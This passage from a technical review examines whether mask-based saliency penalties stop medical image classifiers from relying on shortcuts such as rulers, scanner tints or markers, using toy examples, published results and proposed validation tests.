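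The problem remains when the prompts are boxes instead of text. *Boxes2Pixels* (2026), a paper on defects in industrial images, reports that the general segmentation model SAM may omit thin or low-contrast regions even inside a box that marks the defect. It evaluates its final models against hand-drawn test masks. A developer of a medical classifier could use a similar set of hand-drawn masks to measure how often the generated masks miss a lesion.

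### Deliberately damaged masks

To test how precise the boxes need to be, Rao and colleagues enlarged their training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. If each side grows by 50%, the box has 2.25 times its original area, and more than half of it is new background. Models trained with the outside-share loss localised objects almost as well as with accurate boxes, but localisation became markedly worse with the pixelwise loss, as expected, because that loss trains the map to fill the box. The experiment measured localisation, so it does not show whether a shortcut inside the enlarged boxes would still influence predictions.

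*Sfumato Supervision* (2024) compares more kinds of mask damage, but in networks that learn to outline objects. Shrinking every training mask lowered a score for border accuracy from 17.1 to 8.6, and enlarging every mask had almost the same effect. Randomly shrinking some masks and enlarging the others lowered it only to 15.3. Displacing the masks lowered a separate score for whole masks by 5 points from 30.1, while jittering the corners of the outlines lowered it by less than half a point.

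Random errors apparently cancel to some extent during training, unlike consistent ones. If the same is true of saliency training, a bias shared by all the masks, such as tight outlines or omitted faint edges, will do more harm than ordinary disagreement between annotators.

### Images without a lesion

Even a benign dermoscopy image usually has a lesion to outline, because a mole is a lesion too. A healthy chest X-ray has none, and Faruqui and Dubey, as well as Ben Itzhak and colleagues, apply no saliency penalty to such images.

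A penalty that covers only one class can miss a shortcut that works through the other. The toy classifier from the introduction computes z = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler. Suppose a developer penalises only melanomas, and the network learns to detect bare skin, an input that is 1 when there is no ruler and 0 when there is one. It could then compute

z = 2 × lesion − 3 × bare skin + 3.

Both formulas give the same z for every image, but their saliency maps differ. If attribution is the weight multiplied by the input, the values outside the mask are:

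| Image | Penalised? | Probability of melanoma | Outside mask, ruler formula | Outside mask, bare-skin formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | Yes | 99.3% | 3 | 0 |
| Benign mole, no ruler | No | 12% | 0 | −3 |
| Benign mole with ruler | No | 73% | 3 | 0 |

The constant 3 is not tied to any pixel, so it does not appear in the map. The bare-skin formula therefore avoids the penalty on the melanoma but still gives a false positive on the benign mole beside a ruler. The map shows the formula's use of the background only on benign moles without rulers, and the penalty is not applied to those images. Input gradients could reveal the bare-skin detector on the melanoma, unless the detector's response is flat at zero when a ruler is present.

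Real data can cause the same problem more directly. In the images Nauta and colleagues studied, the coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, so a penalty applied only to malignant images would never act on the patches. Simpson and colleagues' contrast variant of GradMask discourages the network from using a shortcut through its other output, but only on images that the penalty covers.

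Some researchers avoid the question by leaving out healthy images. Hossain and colleagues dropped the "No Finding" images from ChestX-ray8 and the normal scans from their breast ultrasound set because these do not show a specific abnormality. A classifier trained this way may distinguish between diseases, but it has not been trained to recognise healthy patients, which it would need to do in screening.

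Their pneumonia task did include healthy children. The relevant region in that task is the lungs, which are present in both classes. A whole-organ mask lets a developer apply the same penalty to every image, so the loss penalizes saliency on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray whether or not the patient is ill.

Another option is an empty mask, which Figueroa and colleagues used for mouths without a lesion. This suits a map of evidence for the disease, since nothing in a healthy image should count as such evidence. But a map for the healthy class should not be empty, because the network has to base that prediction on something. An empty mask also doesn't work with the outside-share loss, which is always 1 when all the attribution is outside the mask and so has no gradient. The squared penalty still has a gradient, which reduces attribution everywhere.

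A developer could instead train for a uniform saliency map on healthy images, reasoning that a scan is normal only if every part of it is. *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation* (2022) describes a related method, which constrains the saliency maps of brain slices without lesions during training so that lesions in new scans stand out with higher values. The method is meant to outline tumours and bleeding, so it has not tested whether training for a uniform map keeps a diagnostic classifier from using shortcuts. A uniform map would still give 1% of the saliency to a ruler that covers 1% of the image.

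### Evidence outside the lesion

Doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged on a chest X-ray by dividing its width by the width of the chest. In adults, a ratio above 0.5 generally counts as enlarged. A heart 15 cm wide is therefore enlarged in a chest 28 cm wide (0.54) but not in one 32 cm wide (0.47). A network restricted to a box around the heart can measure the heart's width but not the chest's. In Faruqui and Dubey's enlarged-heart task, the loss penalises saliency on the edges of the chest, which the network needs to work out the ratio.

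Other diagnoses can also depend on evidence outside the lesion. A brain tumour can push healthy tissue aside, and this may be visible several centimetres away. Sun damage around a skin lesion can be informative, and telling whether the lesion's edge is sharp or gradual requires pixels on both sides of it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that in microscope images of tumours, it is unclear whether the surrounding tissue should count as relevant.

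Dilating the mask, which adds a band around its edge, restores nearby context but also lets in anything else in the band. Adding 20 pixels on every side of a circular lesion 100 pixels across nearly doubles the mask's area and may bring in surgical ink or part of a ruler. To include the chest edges or distant brain tissue, the band would have to be so wide that the mask excluded very little.

Draelos and Carin tested dilation on a subset of 2,000 training and 1,000 validation scans. They had to shrink their organ masks to the coarse grid of the saliency map, and they tried three methods. With two of them, dilation raised the median AUC slightly, from 0.658 to 0.662 and from 0.661 to 0.671. With the third, it lowered the AUC from 0.679 to 0.654. They chose the third method without dilation because it scored highest, but the results are weak evidence about the effect of dilation because they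 are mixed and there is only one figure per setting.

A whole-organ mask allows more context than a lesion mask. For an enlarged heart, the mask would also have to cover the lungs so that the network could use the width of the chest. On the full dataset, Draelos and Carin found that their organ penalty raised the share of highlighted saliency inside the correct organ from 20.7% to 27.6%, a relative improvement of 33%, but nearly three-quarters of the highlighted saliency still lay outside that organ.

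An example from Draelos and Carin shows how hard it can be to decide which evidence is legitimate. The network trained without the penalty highlighted fat in the body wall when predicting atherosclerosis (diseased arteries) in the great vessels. Obesity is a real risk factor for atherosclerosis, but Draelos and Carin argue that the diagnosis should come from the vessel, since thin patients can have the disease too. For one such patient, the score was 108% above average without the penalty and 157% with it. They also want the network to ignore liver nodules when it looks for a lung nodule, even though the liver may provide a real clue in a patient with metastatic cancer.

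An organ mask does not prevent a classifier from using shortcuts inside the organ. Draelos and Carin warn that a network could detect pneumonia from image-compression artefacts within the lungs. Treatment devices can also be shortcuts. Doctors may use a catheter to drain air from around a collapsed lung, so the catheter predicts the diagnosis and can lie inside the mask.

### Masking the artefact

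A developer who already knows the shortcut can mark only that, as Ross and colleagues did with their grey squares, so the network can still use the edges of the chest or the skin around a mole. An artefact mask also works on healthy images, although it would not catch the bare-skin detector in the toy example, which responds where there is no ruler to mark. The main weakness of an artefact mask is that it covers only the artefacts someone has thought to mark.

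Won, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based classification system of bacterial keratitis and fungal keratitis*, marked both the lesion and an artefact. Infectious keratitis is an infection of the cornea, and doctors need to know whether bacteria or a fungus caused it because the two need different drugs. They photograph the eye under either a broad beam or a narrow slit of light, and the slit leaves a bright band across the picture. Three ophthalmologists drew boxes around the lesions, and a separate set of masks marked the band.

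The system adds two components to a ResNet-50. One trains maps inside the network to highlight the lesion boxes. The other, used only during training, generates a mask over the slit beam and other unhelpful details, then compares the masked and unmasked images so that the network learns to ignore those parts. Won and colleagues tested the components separately, which allows a comparison between lesion masks and artefact masks, although neither component is a penalty on Grad-CAM.

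They trained on 594 photographs of 88 patients and tested on 90 photographs of 19 other patients. They also tested on 98 images from textbooks and Google image search. The reported accuracies correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Training | Broad beam (of 44) | Slit beam (of 46) | Both types (of 90) | Textbooks and web (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 38 | 73 | 63 |
| Lesion boxes | 38 | 39 | 77 | 66 |
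| Artefact masks | 37 | 38 | 75 | 64 |
| Both | 40 | 39 | 79 | 70 |

With both components, accuracy on the hospital's photographs rose from 81.1% to 87.8%. But the artefact masks did not improve accuracy on slit-beam photographs, which have the bright band. They added two correct answers on broad-beam photographs, whether or not the lesion boxes were also used. The masks may have helped the network learn from the two types of photograph together, or they may have suppressed eyelashes and blood vessels, which appear in both types. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the 19 test patients contributed almost five photographs each on average.

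The gain was similar on the outside images, but performance there remained poor. The full system recognised 15 of the 36 fungal infections, compared with 12 after ordinary training.

Won and colleagues also report that the overlap between map and lesion box rose from 17.5% to 48.9%. They used Grad-CAM for the ordinary network and the trained internal map for the new one, so part of the increase may come from the change of map. Most of the misdiagnosed photographs they show are of eyes stained with dye, and in these the new map often spread well beyond the lesion. The artefact masks were designed for the slit beam, not the dye.

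## Why a corrected map can leave the decision unchanged

Even a flawless mask constrains only the saliency map, and the map can change while the predictions stay nearly the same. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) note this for text classifiers in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, and Dembinsky and colleagues note it for image classifiers. With mask penalties, it can happen because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes, because a Grad-CAM cell depends on pixels far outside the square it covers, or because the shortcut lies inside the mask.

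### A shortcut with no slope where the data lie

Let s be 1 when a ruler is in the picture and 0 when it is not, and suppose the logit contains the term

σ(20(s − 0.5)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The term is 0.00005 without a ruler and 0.99995 with one, so adding a ruler raises the logit by almost 1. Its derivative with respect to s is 20σ(1 − σ), which is about 0.0009 in both cases. If the network used s itself instead, its predictions would be almost the same, but the derivative would be 1 and the squared penalty would be more than a million times larger.

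Multiplying the term by 3 gives the ruler the same influence as in the toy classifier from the introduction. The squared penalty is then 0.000007, compared with 9 for the linear version. Using the ruler lowered the classification loss on the toy melanoma by 0.12, so λ would have to exceed about 16,000 for the penalty to outweigh that reduction.

The slope is still there, but it is concentrated around s = 0.5, where it reaches 5, and no training image contains half a ruler. Training can also arrive at this shape without any special design. The table replaces the 20 in the formula with a steepness k:

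| k | Effect of adding the ruler | Derivative at s = 0 and s = 1 | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 |

Once k is above about 3, a steeper curve both lowers the penalty and strengthens the shortcut. When rulers appear mostly in images of melanomas, a stronger shortcut also lowers the classification loss.

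### Why smoothness matters

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse this weakness for a regression with two input features, the second of which is the shortcut. They fit it with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution over functions. Each feature has a length scale θ that sets how slowly the function varies along that feature. They require the slope along the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point, which is the best result a gradient penalty could achieve.

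Let q be the expected value of 1/θ², so that a small q means a smooth function. According to their first theorem, moving the shortcut by δ changes the fitted function by at least a multiple of δ × q. Zero slope at the training points therefore carries over to other inputs only if q is very small. The theorem is better evidence that smoothness matters than that a gradient penalty must fail, because its proof uses approximations and the stated bound leaves out factors that depend on the labels and can be negative. If every label were zero, for example, the fitted function would be zero everywhere, and moving the shortcut would not change it.

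The same effect appears in a small experiment by Heo and colleagues, who trained a three-layer neural network on points in a plane and penalised its slope in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and so smooths the whole network, straightened the boundary. In a lesion classifier, however, weight decay flattens the response to the lesion as well as the response to rulers.

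### Changing the background during training

Heo and colleagues propose using the mask differently. The network must give the right answer even when the irrelevant pixels change, so the loss becomes

classification loss + α × (worst classification loss when irrelevant pixels change by up to κ).

Finding the true worst case is usually too hard, so they try three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for a harmful change in seven steps. The third, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of pixel values through the network layer by layer to compute a range guaranteed to contain each logit.

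This loss also penalizes the steep ruler term. For a benign mole without a ruler, the logit 2 × lesion + 3σ(20(s − 0.5)) rises from −2 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, so the worst loss is 1.31. A network that ignored the ruler would have a loss of 0.127. The squared gradient penalty on the same image is still 0.000007.

Their second theorem limits how much the shortcut can change the function after such training:

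|change| ≤ 2 × C × q × δ_max × f_max.

Here δ_max is the largest change in the shortcut and f_max is the largest value of the function. C measures the gaps in coverage as the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest one on which training has made the loss small. Better coverage reduces C, which lowers the limit without making the function smoother.

Adding random noise to irrelevant pixels works less well when the shortcut occupies many of them. Heo and colleagues give a linear example in which D irrelevant pixels all equal the label, while the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. After training with random noise, the relevant feature has a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that is 50% for 10 irrelevant pixels but 1% for 1,000. The noise in separate pixels averages out, so the network can still recover the shortcut by combining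 them. Heo and colleagues therefore combine perturbations with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

Their medical test used the ISIC images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, and the masks marked the patches. The table gives accuracy in each group as an average of three runs, and the last column averages the two groups without patches:

| Training | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Cancer (%) | Average without patches (%) |
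|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| IBP | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

Heo and colleagues emphasise accuracy in the worst group, which rose from 55.9% to 60.2% with the gradient penalty, 64.4% with PGD and 67.5% with the combination. The results on images without patches, in the last column, are less encouraging. Most of the methods classified more benign lesions correctly but missed more cancers, and the gradient penalty lost more accuracy on cancers than it gained on benign lesions. This shift could mean that the network stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer, or only that it predicted "benign" more often.

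Painting over the patches tests more directly whether the networks use them. On benign images that had contained patches, this lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 81.6% for the IBP-trained network and from 99.0% to 62.2% for the PGD-trained one. Both networks apparently still used the patch, although the results varied by about 17 points between runs and the painted area may itself have caused errors. Heo and colleagues do not report this test for ordinary training or the gradient penalty alone, so it does not show how much IBP or PGD training helped.

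They used a small network without pretraining, and interval bound propagation (IBP) does not scale well to large networks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does, but it made training take 4.9 times as long, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty.

A test on handwritten digits gives the clearest example of a saliency map that doesn't match the network's decisions. Half of each training image was a coloured decoy that gave away the digit, and in the test images the decoy matched a different digit. Accuracy was 15.1% after ordinary training, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 68.1% with IBP and 96.9% with both. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP, so the first network seemed to have almost stopped using the decoy. But accuracy on the hardest digit was about the same, at 46.2% and 47.6%. Relative to the gradient on the digit itself, the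 decoy's gradient was larger with the gradient penalty (0.26) than with IBP (0.05), which means that much of the apparent correction came from shrinking the gradient across the whole map.

Penalising a more elaborate map, integrated gradients, did not solve the problem and gave an accuracy of only 26.7% on the digits. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real image, so it would detect the steep ruler term if the baseline had no ruler. In a small vision transformer, supervising the attention map raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.0%, whereas PGD raised it to 64.6%.

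### What a Grad-CAM cell contains

Input gradients refer to particular pixels, whereas Grad-CAM scores the cells of a late layer, and each cell may depend on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. This field grows with every layer. If two layers each use 3 × 3 windows that move two positions at a time, a cell in the first layer covers a region 3 pixels across, and a cell in the second covers one 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels across.

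*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a receptive field of 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50, although the cells in that layer are only 32 pixels apart. Even a corner cell's field covers all of a 224-pixel image, so a cell over the lesion can carry information about a marker anywhere in the image.

This gives the network a way to satisfy the penalty without giving up the ruler. Consider the 2 × 2 grid used earlier to explain Grad-CAM, with the same channel values and weights, but in a network that averages each channel over all positions before the final linear layer. The ruler channel is active only in the bottom-right cell, with a value of 2. Now suppose the earlier layers learn to report the ruler in the top-left cell, over the lesion:

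| | Ruler reported at bottom right | Ruler reported at top left |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (lesion) | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right (ruler) | 2 | 0 |
| Share inside the mask | 40% | 80% |

The ruler channel still averages 0.5, so the logit and every false alarm stay the same. HiResCAM, which agrees with Grad-CAM in such a network, would produce the same map. Input gradients could still reveal the ruler, because its pixels affect the logit regardless of which cell responds to them.

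Even deleting the background cells would not stop background information from reaching the classifier through the lesion cells. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes "late masking", which multiplies the final feature map by a shrunken mask before classification. Information about a ruler would survive that step if it was encoded in a lesion cell.

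It is unclear how often networks do this. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field in a bell curve, and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. If the curve had a standard deviation of 60 pixels, a pixel 60 pixels from the centre would have 61% of the central pixel's influence, and one 180 pixels away would have 1%. Information about a ruler next to a mole could then reach the lesion's cells much more easily than information about a hospital marker in the far corner of an X-ray.

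Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrate the mismatch between cells and pixels with a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They modified a VGG16 so that its classification layers ignored the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature grid. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. They then showed the network pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip, where the map's L2 norm was about 22% of the norm of the whole map. A penalty could remove that saliency without changing any predictions, because the network was not using those cells.

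HiResCAM assigned nothing to the hidden strip, but it left the bottom 61% of the image blank. The blank area outside the strip, 37% of the image, contains pixels that can affect the output, because the receptive fields of the cells above extend into it. A ruler in that area could influence the prediction while a penalty on the area's HiResCAM saliency stayed at zero.

### Shortcuts inside the mask

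Some shortcuts cover the lesion as well as the background. A scanner may leave a fine texture across the whole X-ray, or one clinic's camera may give every photograph a warm tint. If that clinic sees mostly cancer patients, the tint predicts cancer. The benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues includes a colour cast over the full image to represent such shifts.

Suppose a network computes z = 2 × lesion + 3 × tint and estimates the tint by averaging over all pixels. On a tinted melanoma, where lesion and tint both equal 1, the tint contributes 3 to z. If the lesion covers 20% of the image, 0.6 of that contribution comes from inside the mask and 2.4 from outside, so 2.6 of the total attribution of 5, or 52%, is inside. An outside-mass penalty pushes the network to estimate the tint from the lesion pixels alone, giving each of them five times its previous weight. Because the tint is the same everywhere,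 z does not change for any image. All the attribution is now inside the mask, but the classifier relies on the camera's tint as much as before.

A penalty that depends only on location cannot detect this, because the tint and the evidence of disease occupy the same pixels. Heo and colleagues' perturbations miss it for the same reason if they change only the background. A developer could randomly vary the tint of the training images, but colour is also evidence of melanoma, so strong variation could hide real signs of the disease.

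### When a penalty does constrain the decision

These failures depend on conditions that a developer can partly control. For a smooth function, a small gradient does limit larger changes. If the slope along the shortcut is g at a training point and the second derivative is never larger than H, moving the shortcut by a distance d changes the output by at most

|g| × d + H × d²/2.

With g = 0.0009, H = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit is 0.05, so the ruler could hardly affect the diagnosis. For the steep ruler term, H is 38 and the limit is about 19, which is too loose to be useful when the actual change is 1. In a linear classifier, H is zero, so the gradient gives the exact effect.

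ReLU networks have kinks, so this formula does not apply to them directly. Heo and colleagues show that in a two-layer ReLU network with zero gradient at the training points, the possible change still grows with the size of the weights and the distance moved. Smaller weights therefore limit this change, but they also somewhat weaken the network's response to the lesion.

Intermediate examples can partly replace this smoothness. If the training set contained a half-faded ruler with s = 0.5, the derivative of the steep term there would be 5 and its squared penalty 25, so the penalty would detect the steep change between the two values. This may help explain why Ross and colleagues succeeded with the grey squares, whose shade varied with the digit. The penalty measured the slope at several shades, not just with and without a square.

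The shortcut must also be separable from the evidence of disease, both in the image and in the map. A ruler beside a mole is separable in a map of input gradients, but perhaps not in a Grad-CAM map with receptive fields as wide as the image. The shortcut's size matters too. Heo and colleagues report that all the methods did equally well on an earlier version of the decoy digits, so they made the test harder by enlarging the decoy to half the image.

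Finally, the masks have to cover every shortcut on every image where the network could use it, including images that show no disease. Heo and colleagues marked only the coloured patches in the ISIC experiment, and they acknowledge that this left other spurious correlations unmarked. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution penalties can work when the target reflects the real cause of the label. Their example comes from materials testing, where researchers derived the target map for a crack detector from the stress field around the crack's tip. A lesion outline, by contrast, shows where the disease is but not which features inside the outline justify the diagnosis.

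## Testing whether the classifier has changed

A better-placed saliency map does not prove that the classifier has changed, so a developer also has to select or edit images and record how the diagnoses respond. The tests below start with the classifier's behaviour and end with the map:

| Test | Result if the classifier now relies on the lesion | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
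| Accuracy where the shortcut no longer predicts the label | Rises | Better features in general, or a lucky training run |
| Accuracy on lesion-only images | Rises | Practice with cut-out images during training |
| Accuracy on shortcut-only images | Falls towards chance | The network has become unsure about any edited image |
| Localisation, with the training map and an unrelated one | Rises for both | The network still uses a shortcut inside the mask |
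| Deletion and insertion | No fixed direction, because these tests grade the map | The choice of replacement pixels |

The whole sequence needs to be repeated with several random seeds, the numbers that set a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. If the first three tests show no change, higher localisation means only that the saliency map has moved.

### Breaking the link between shortcut and label

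The toy classifier from the introduction, z = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler, misdiagnoses only benign moles photographed with a ruler. If half of the test images show benign moles and 10% of those moles have a ruler beside them, its accuracy is 95%. If the developer instead selects images so that half of the benign moles have a ruler, its accuracy is 75%. A penalty that removed the fault could raise accuracy by 5 percentage points on the first test set and 25 on the second.

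Developers can build the second kind of test set by selecting photographs or by editing them. Selection keeps the images natural, but moles photographed with rulers may differ from the others in more than the ruler. In the data of Nauta and colleagues, for example, the benign lesions beside coloured patches were easier to classify. Editing keeps the lesion the same but may leave traces that affect the network. With either method, developers should report accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and shortcut, because an average can hide a gain in one group and a loss in another.

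### Why ordinary validation data cannot set λ

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles, and rulers appear in 95% of the melanoma images and 5% of the benign ones. A network trained without a penalty learns to use only the ruler, while one trained with λ = 0.5 learns to use only the lesion, which it classifies correctly 85% of the time.

| | Validation images from the same source | Images with rulers equally common in both classes |
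|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, reads the ruler | 95% | 50% |
| λ = 0.5, reads the lesion | 85% | 85% |

A developer who picks the highest validation accuracy will choose λ = 0. Collecting more validation images from the same source does not help, because the ruler predicts the diagnosis in those images too.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) show in *SpurBreast* that choosing a network by validation accuracy can fail badly on real scans when the validation set has the same bias as the training set. In both sets, every breast MRI slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. They tried three optimisers, four learning rates and three levels of weight decay, and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. This ResNet-50 scored 99% on the validation set but 52% on test patients for whom field strength did not predict the label.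 Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern.

When they trained a ResNet-50 on randomly chosen patients, so that there was no such shortcut, it scored about 75% in validation and 77% in testing. A penalty that made the network ignore the scanner would probably have lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 points, and the search would have rejected it. They did not try a mask penalty, which would have suited this shortcut poorly because field strength affects the tumour as well as its surroundings.

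The same problem affects the decision about when to stop training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly on shifted test data, and suggests that shortcuts in the validation set are a major reason.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One rule it examines leaves out each data source in turn. With images from four hospitals, a developer would train on three and test on the fourth, repeat this until each hospital has been left out once, and pick the λ with the best average result. This works if the hospitals have different shortcuts, but if all four photograph suspicious moles with a ruler, the rule still favours a λ that lets the classifier rely on the ruler. *An Empirical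 Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a separate validation source in which the shortcut is weaker than in the training data but stronger than in the test data.

The developer could also give each combination of diagnosis and ruler equal weight in the validation score. In the example, the network that reads rulers would then score 50% and the other 85%, so the developer would choose correctly. But with 200 validation images, only five would show a melanoma without a ruler and only five a benign mole with one. Each of those images would change its group's accuracy by 20 points, and if the true accuracy in a group were 85%, the estimate would have a standard error of 16 points.

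In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods using few images and a strong shortcut that was also present in the validation set. They conclude that having too few images from rare groups makes tuning unreliable. They also argue that earlier studies overestimated how robust these methods are in practice, because those studies often had plenty of rare-group images to tune on.

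Some researchers tune on the shifted test set itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and want researchers to declare it and limit how often they consult the test data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) warns that it inflates results more than tuning on an ordinary test set does, because the best settings for shifted data probably differ greatly from those for the training data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that on ordinary benchmarks, tuning on the test set raised every architecture's accuracy by about the same amount and left the ranking unchanged, but every architecture in that comparison had the same opportunity to tune. A network without a mask penalty has no λ to tune, so it would not share in the increase.

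### Lesion-only and shortcut-only images

Hiding part of the image tests more directly what the classifier relies on. If it relies on the lesion, it should still make the correct diagnosis when everything but the lesion is hidden, and should do no better than chance when only the ruler is visible.

In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues ran a version of this test on 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on whole images distinguished patients with each condition from those without it better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for three of the five.

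Part of this result may come from editing the images. The network was not trained on lungs cut out against black, and an unfamiliar image can cause errors even if the network normally uses the lungs. Networks trained and tested on cut-out lungs did well, so the cut-outs contain usable evidence. Images with the lungs hidden also still show the heart, which is legitimate evidence for diagnosing an enlarged heart.

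But legitimate evidence can hardly explain all of the networks' performance. Networks trained on images with a whole box around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks probably used more than those three facts. When Sourget and colleagues showed a radiology resident images with the lungs hidden, the resident recognised two of the 35 cases of the five conditions.

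A cut-out can also reveal the diagnosis through its shape. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma from retinal photographs, some of which showed only the optic disc. When they slightly enlarged the masks for only one class, the AUC of the network trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. Doctors use the ratio of the disc's central cup to the whole disc, but the network was apparently using the size of the visible area. In a lesion-only test for melanoma, the outline of the cut-out reveals the lesion's size and border. Using boxes instead of outlines hides the border but still reveals the size.

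### Four ways to use the same mask

Dembinsky and colleagues applied all these kinds of test to images they had built. Each image is a small greyscale picture of a clothing item from Fashion-MNIST, pasted onto a photograph from CIFAR-10. The network classifies the item into one of ten classes. The images are not medical, but they come with exact masks and shortcuts of known strength.

There were three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, the type of photograph in the background, and a tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the shifted test set it matched in 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer on 20,000 images per setting, and compared four additions to the classification loss:

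| Objective | What is added to the loss |
|---|---|
| Invariance | The share of attribution outside the mask |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between map and mask |
| Sufficiency | Classification loss on a copy that shows only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | Divergence from equal probabilities on a copy with the clothing hidden |

Invariance is the outside-share loss, computed from input gradients. Alignment also pushes the map to fill the mask, as the pixelwise losses do. The alignment loss is still 0.68 for a map that highlights only 10 of a mask's 100 pixels, all equally. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to edit the training images and do not use a saliency map.

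The sufficiency objective improved accuracy on the shifted test set the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for invariance and alignment. It worked best against corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when everything except the clothing is removed. It helped less against the tint, because the cut-out clothing is still tinted. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. None of the objectives made a notable difference when the training data had no shortcut. The transformer had less room to improve because it started from higher accuracy, but its results followed the same pattern.

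Accuracy often fell on test images where the shortcut still predicted the class, as expected if the network had stopped using the shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance by subtracting accuracy on shortcut-only images from accuracy on clothing-only images. Sufficiency again gave the clearest improvement for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. However, this test favours sufficiency because the clothing-only test images, like the extra training images, have the average colour in place of the background. The gains on the shifted test set are better evidence, since those images are not cut out.

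The way Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ also makes the accuracy gains look somewhat too large. They tried five values, took the median accuracy of five seeds for each, and for the main results selected the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set itself. If λ had no effect and accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five medians would still be about 0.6 points above the true accuracy on average. Averaging over many settings would not remove this bias. It matters little for a gain of 4.8 points but could account for a fair part of a gain of 1.6.

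However, the penalties may have been too weak to show their full effect. The invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the transformer, and λ never exceeded 1. Ross and colleagues recommended making the two losses roughly equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ changed the maps and that larger values added little. If the maps responded fully while behaviour hardly changed, that would support their view that maps are easier to correct than decisions, though a higher λ might still change behaviour more.

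### When an edited image gives the wrong answer

The four objectives come from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, who trained networks to answer questions about pictures. They divided each picture into regions around detected objects and used annotations of which regions mattered. In the table, "shifted questions" come from a test set with a different mix of question types, and the last two columns come from pictures in which some regions were replaced. All figures are percentages:

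| Training | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, shifted questions | Accuracy with only the important regions | Same answer when other regions return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 77.9 |
| Invariance | 71.4 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 76.3 |
| Alignment | 72.0 | 41.6 | 61.2 | 79.5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9 | 40.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 86.6 |

Invariance is meant to stop irrelevant regions from influencing the answer. It raised accuracy on the shifted questions by 2.1 points, but the answers were no more stable than before when irrelevant regions returned. The gain in accuracy therefore probably did not come from the model relying less on those regions.

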